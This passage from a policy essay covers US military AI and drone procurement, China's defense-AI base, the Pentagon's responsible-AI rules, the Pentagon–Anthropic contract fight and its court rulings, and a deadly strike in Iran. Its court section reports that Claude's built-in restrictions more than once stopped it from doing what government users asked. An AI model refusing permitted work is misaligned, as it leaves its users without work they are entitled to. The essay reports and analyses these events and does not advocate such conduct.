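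The contests provide some evidence that competition works. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometers, and that the second Gauntlet took place about half a year later. The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners and wants more than 200,000 by 2027. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that in October Hegseth promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and asked for roughly $50 billion to speed up production. Even if "this year" meant the fiscal year that had just begun, production would have to grow many times over.

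### Innovation by order of the deputy secretary

Hicks's launch of Replicator fits awkwardly with the claim that American ingenuity comes up from the ranks. She and a few aides developed it in her office, where they first called it a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". They consulted widely, but they kept the name and the choice of drones out of the charter that circulated in the Pentagon. The offices of the service secretaries received the final speech only the evening before she gave it. Hicks and Sherman say they wanted to keep anyone from weakening or delaying the plan. They blame the department's "bottom-up, business-as-usual culture" for the friction that followed. Two months after the speech, Hicks signed the foreword to a strategy that praised distributing authority and innovating at the edge.

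Hicks and Sherman give earlier examples of the same resistance. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, recalled that no senior official, civilian or military, supported his crash program to buy vehicles that protect troops from roadside bombs. He also struggled to get Air Force leaders to accept drones. The Navy spent years on a drone that could strike targets from an aircraft carrier, then turned it into a refueling tanker. Hicks and Sherman think the people are often willing, and they credit officers and officials at many levels who wanted Replicator to work. The problem is that any one of dozens of offices could stop a program, but no office could approve one alone.

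Haley and colleagues reached a similar view after 29 interviews with people in Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities. They named resistance from the services as one of four main obstacles, and the involvement of senior leaders as among the things that helped most. This fits badly with the idea of a contest between free initiative and central command, because the United States used central command to get its new idea started in procurement.

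Hegseth has gone further in the same direction. In June 2026 he created a single office for nearly all drone programs, answering to the deputy secretary. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office can order the services to shift money and can stop any system from reaching the field. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due by October 2027. He promised that it would move decisions and money closer to front-line units, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A strong central office could clear the way for soldiers and engineers to experiment, or it could become another obstacle.

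Congress slowed Replicator as well. When it doesn't pass a budget on time, a stopgap law mostly freezes spending at the previous year's amounts, line by line, so money can't easily move to anything new. The Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such laws since 2011. The 2024 defense budget arrived six months late, and in 2025 Congress passed only a year-long stopgap. Albon (2024) reported in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* that the 2024 bill gave the program $200 million, far less than Hicks had predicted. Hicks and Sherman say the public figure was deliberately lower than the real one, to hide what the money was buying.

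Democratic checks cause some of this delay. Senate appropriators refused to let the Pentagon start new programs freely between budgets, arguing that this would undermine Congress's constitutional power over spending. A free country has good reasons to keep that rule, but no similar reason to pass its budgets half a year late.

### The parts come from China

By 2026 the Pentagon was ordering drones faster than factories could make them. Roblin blames the slow Drone Dominance deliveries on a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts made outside China, as American law requires for military drones. The program's officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to give manufacturers a reason to build new plants. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of small drones using cheap Chinese parts. Even Ukraine, probably the best example of a democracy innovating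 with drones in wartime, depends on Chinese industry.

The leading company is DJI of Shenzhen, which Hicks and Sherman say had "all but cornered" the market for small commercial drones and many of their components. DJI is state-supported, as they say, but it is also a private firm that grew by selling better and cheaper camera drones to hobbyists and filmmakers around the world. It is therefore not a good example of state direction either failing or succeeding. An authoritarian country can have fierce commercial competition in products that don't threaten the ruling party.

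Hicks has described Chinese firms as "talented fast followers", meaning that they improve on other people's inventions. In small drones, American companies are the followers, and the Pentagon is now paying them to catch up. In a long war, being able to replace ten thousand lost drones in a week may also matter more than having had the idea first.

China is also using military-civil fusion to bring in more military suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were non-traditional vendors, or firms with no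 reported state ownership, and most of those firms were founded after 2010.

That is close to Replicator's share of newcomers, though the definitions differ. The count also excludes secret contracts, and a signed contract doesn't prove that the software works or that soldiers use it. But the count does show that the PLA is not relying on a few slow-moving state firms, contrary to the assumption on which the American argument tends to rest.

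### A lead of months in AI models

The United States has a much better case in AI models. In late 2026 the strongest public models all came from American companies. The best downloadable models were Chinese and some months behind. An army can run a downloaded model on its own computers without the developer's permission, and a slightly older model may be good enough for many military jobs.

American officials say much of the Chinese progress is copied. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said Washington saw distillation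 as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Either answer weakens part of the American argument. If distillation is the main reason, American companies are the innovators, but their rivals can copy them within months. If it is a minor one, Chinese laboratories are innovating a good deal themselves. Washington's remaining comfort is that copying a model's answers doesn't supply the advanced chips needed to run it for a whole army.

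### "Already over"

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, was the bluntest dissenter from inside the Pentagon. He resigned in September 2021 and told the Financial Times the next month that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was "already over". He complained about Pentagon bureaucracy and long debates over AI ethics, and said that Google was reluctant to work with the military while Chinese companies had to work with their government.

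The Air Force replied politely that its secretary had discussed Chaillan's recommendations with him and thanked him for his work. Later events did more than this reply to counter his argument. Google won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract in 2022, and by January 2026 Hegseth was thanking it for its AI models. Companies can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, as its dispute with Anthropic showed, but most of the leading American AI firms now want its business. The Chinese defense experts in Bresnick's 2024 review had doubts about their own side's AI.

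Chaillan's complaint about bureaucracy has more support so far than his forecast, which can't be judged until 2036 at the earliest. Hicks's own review of how the Pentagon innovates, begun the year Chaillan resigned, found more than 40 barriers. Chaillan has since founded Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to government agencies, including the military, so he seems to think something can still be done.

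## Democratic values and responsible-use rules as a military advantage

On 5 March 2024, Hicks told a conference in Tampa that the American innovation system led the world because it was "powered by a free and open society, committed to responsible-use values and ideals", Nextgov reported. She said the advantage would always go to the country that used AI "better, faster, smarter and safer". She was presenting safety, which militaries usually treat as a burden, as one of the reasons the United States would win.

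Democratic values and responsible-use rules give the United States a military advantage only if rules about testing and accountability make AI systems more reliable, and soldiers trust and use them more as a result. American values also have to attract allies, engineers and companies. The US government has to leave those companies alone too, because Hicks's argument again included her January line about not making innovation "toe the party line". China could test its software just as carefully without becoming a democracy, but it would find it much harder to copy a government that lets companies refuse its requests.

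### What the rules required

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They required people to remain responsible for how they developed and used AI systems. Developers had to take deliberate steps against unintended bias ("equitable") and keep methods and data open to audit ("traceable"). They also had to define what each system was for and test it for that use throughout its life ("reliable"). Operators needed a way to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways ("governable").

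In June 2022 the Pentagon turned these into a work plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. One of its six headings was "warfighter trust", which the planners wanted to earn through training, testing, monitoring of systems in use, confidence measures for algorithms' answers, and user feedback.

Autonomous weapons had their own rule, Directive 3000.09, which Hicks reissued in January 2023. It defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials had to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems were exempt, and the deputy secretary could waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

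The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, and it left "appropriate" undefined. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometer box for two hours and attack any enemy radar it recognizes has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody has to approve the particular radar. Because the directive governed weapons, it barely applied to software that recommends targets to a human who then orders the strike.

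### Do tested systems earn soldiers' trust?

The best experiment on this question, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries a military-style identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also affected participants' responses.

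The finding gives Hicks some support, because a reputation for competence changes what people do. But the effect came from a description alone, which any seller could provide. The participants also faced no danger, so the result may not carry over to a crew under fire.

Soldiers can trust a machine too much as well as too little. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, blamed uncritical trust in automation. An army needs soldiers who know when the system is likely to be wrong, and Hicks's rules help only if the test results reach operators in a form they can use.

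Critics such as Chaillan complained that debates about ethics slowed the Pentagon down. The usual reply is that soldiers don't use tools they distrust, so skipping tests shortens the schedule without getting a tool into use any sooner. This argument is convincing when soldiers are free to ignore the software, but much less so when a general orders everyone to use it, which is also when excessive trust does the most damage.

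The Chinese defense experts in Bresnick's 2024 review also worried about trusting AI in combat, so concern about reliability is not unique to democracies. The American record with allies looks better. By October 2024, almost 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, and China was not among them. But signing a declaration takes little effort and doesn't commit a country to share data or fight alongside anyone.

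### "Imperfect alignment"

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He rejected "equitable AI" and said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The matching passage in the Department of War strategy memo contains nothing about audits or switching off a system that misbehaves. In the memo, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, though he didn't formally repeal the 2020 principles. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. "Lawful" is a weaker limit than it may sound, since no US law prohibits autonomous weapons as such.

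He wrote in the memo that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that included "test and evaluation and certification", but the wording leaves it unclear whether he saw testing as an obstacle or as something to be freed from obstacles. A new board could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law, which would include many of the responsible-AI rules.

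Whether speed should take priority over more testing depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time today and would be right 99% of the time after six more months of testing, and each right answer brings one unit of benefit.

| Harm from one wrong answer | 100 uses today | 100 uses after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (a supply form) | 90 − 10 = +80 | 99 − 1 = +98 |
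| 50 units (a target) | 90 − 500 = −410 | 99 − 50 = +49 |

The supply tool should be released now, because six months of use is worth more than the small improvement gained by waiting. The targeting tool does more harm than good until somebody fixes it. Hegseth made the same judgment about both in his memo.

His side reasonably answers that commercial models improve so fast that one is already obsolete by the time it passes a long test. Waiting can also lead to deaths in a war. But his 30-day deadline for putting new models into use leaves little time to find out how a model fails in combat.

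### The fight over Claude

The new contract language soon led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and made an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

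In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

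The Pentagon argues that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If each supplier added its own conditions, the rules of American warfare would vary by supplier. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an attack can't reasonably wait for a company to answer. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

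Amodei accepted much of the principle, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he claimed a supplier's right to refuse to sell a product for a job he thought it would do badly. Similarly, an aircraft maker can publish a maximum safe speed without making the air force's decisions. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was also about civil liberties.

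On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

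The formal measures that followed were narrower than his post. Government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled mostly for Anthropic. The 2010 law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government justified the label with a four-page memo by Michael that warned of hidden backdoors. Its lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

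Lin also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, in which he wrote of a new contract that "we are very close here". She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had acted without first giving it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy AI elsewhere.

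The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case concerning a 2018 supply chain law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, rather than Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

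Lin had read one such refusal differently. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version built for national security work. She also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. This largely answers the sabotage theory, but not the worry Katsas raised at a hearing in May, that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". The Pentagon also depends on the next model, and the supplier decides how to train it.

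Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the label under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

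### Free to refuse, at a price

A customer can insist on its own terms without making anyone toe a party line, so Hicks's claim would have held if the Pentagon had simply bought from a competitor. But Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service". Anthropic's unrebutted estimate was that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if a court reinstated them.

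Still, Anthropic refused in public, sued the government, and won in one court. A Chinese company that defied the PLA could not expect an independent judge to rule for it. Despite the government's hostility, by April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, which the company was offering for cyber defense.

The American system protected a dissenting company, but late and only in part. The elected officials in charge tried to punish the company, and the courts protected it. The officials' attempt weakens the part of Hicks's claim that credited the government with restraint.

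Technology trade groups, former military service secretaries and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, while the docket lists one brief supporting the government. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That risk may deter some firms from defense work, but it hasn't yet deterred most of the leading ones, and a few probably welcomed the loss of a competitor.

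### The school in Minab

In her Tampa speech, Hicks said the Pentagon would "always have a human responsible for the use of force". The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order on Anthropic, tested that promise. Maven, the software company Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, though many teams would have been working at once.

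One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

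Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June, according to The Next Web, that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His ignorance is plausible, given Lin's finding that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. That lack of visibility also means Anthropic can't investigate, so the public has to rely on the Pentagon's own inquiry.

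David Oakley, who spoke at the same conference as Hicks, had warned that keeping a human in the loop for accountability can "give a false sense" that somebody is reducing the risk, according to the Global and National Security Institute. An officer may approve a target without the time or information to notice that the building is now a school. Hicks's promise would still technically hold, since a human was responsible. The Pentagon could show whether this happened at Minab by publishing who approved the target, what the software showed them, and how long they had to look at it.
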